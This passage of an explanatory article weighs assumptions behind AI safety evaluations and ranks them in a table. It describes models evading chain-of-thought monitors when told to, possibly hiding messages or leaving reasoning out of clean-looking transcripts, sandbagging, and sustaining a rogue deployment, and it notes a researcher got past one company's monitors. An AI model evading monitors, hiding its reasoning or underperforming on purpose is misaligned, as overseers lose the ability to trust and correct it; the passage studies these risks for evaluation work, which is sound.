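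OpenAI still sees value in monitoring the model's written reasoning. Its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That would leave the most complex plans visible for now, although models may become able to do more tasks without writing anything down.

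Evaluators can test the assumption that a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a dangerous task by comparing its success rate with and without written reasoning. If the rate hardly changes, a clean transcript is little evidence that the model isn't doing the task covertly. Evidence that a model had evaded its monitors on a hard task, when nobody had told it to hide what it was doing, would count more heavily against the assumption.

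### Which assumption is most exposed?

The ranking below is a judgement about how much depends on each assumption and how strong the evidence against it is.

| Rank | Assumption | What depends on it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written reasoning shows what a model is doing | Checks for sandbagging, cheating and hidden aims | Moderate, mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitors |
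| 2 | Task suites are hard enough for the next model | Time horizons and comparisons with capability thresholds | Strong for METR's older suite, weak so far for its new one |
| 3 | Limited capability prevents catastrophe | Much of the case for releasing current models | Moderate for a shrinking margin, weak for its having gone |
| 4 | Serious misalignment would be visible | Confidence that developers would catch a dangerous model | Weak, because good alignment could also explain the drop in misbehaviour |

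Written reasoning comes first because evaluators use it to check the other three and could easily miss its failure. They can see when a model has solved nearly every task in a suite, but they may not be able to tell an honest model's clean transcript from one by a model that has learned to leave things out.

If the assumptions were ranked only by the consequences of being wrong, the assumption that models have limited capability would come first. If models could already sustain a rogue deployment, safety would depend on their alignment and on monitoring, and a METR researcher got past the monitors at one leading company with modest effort.
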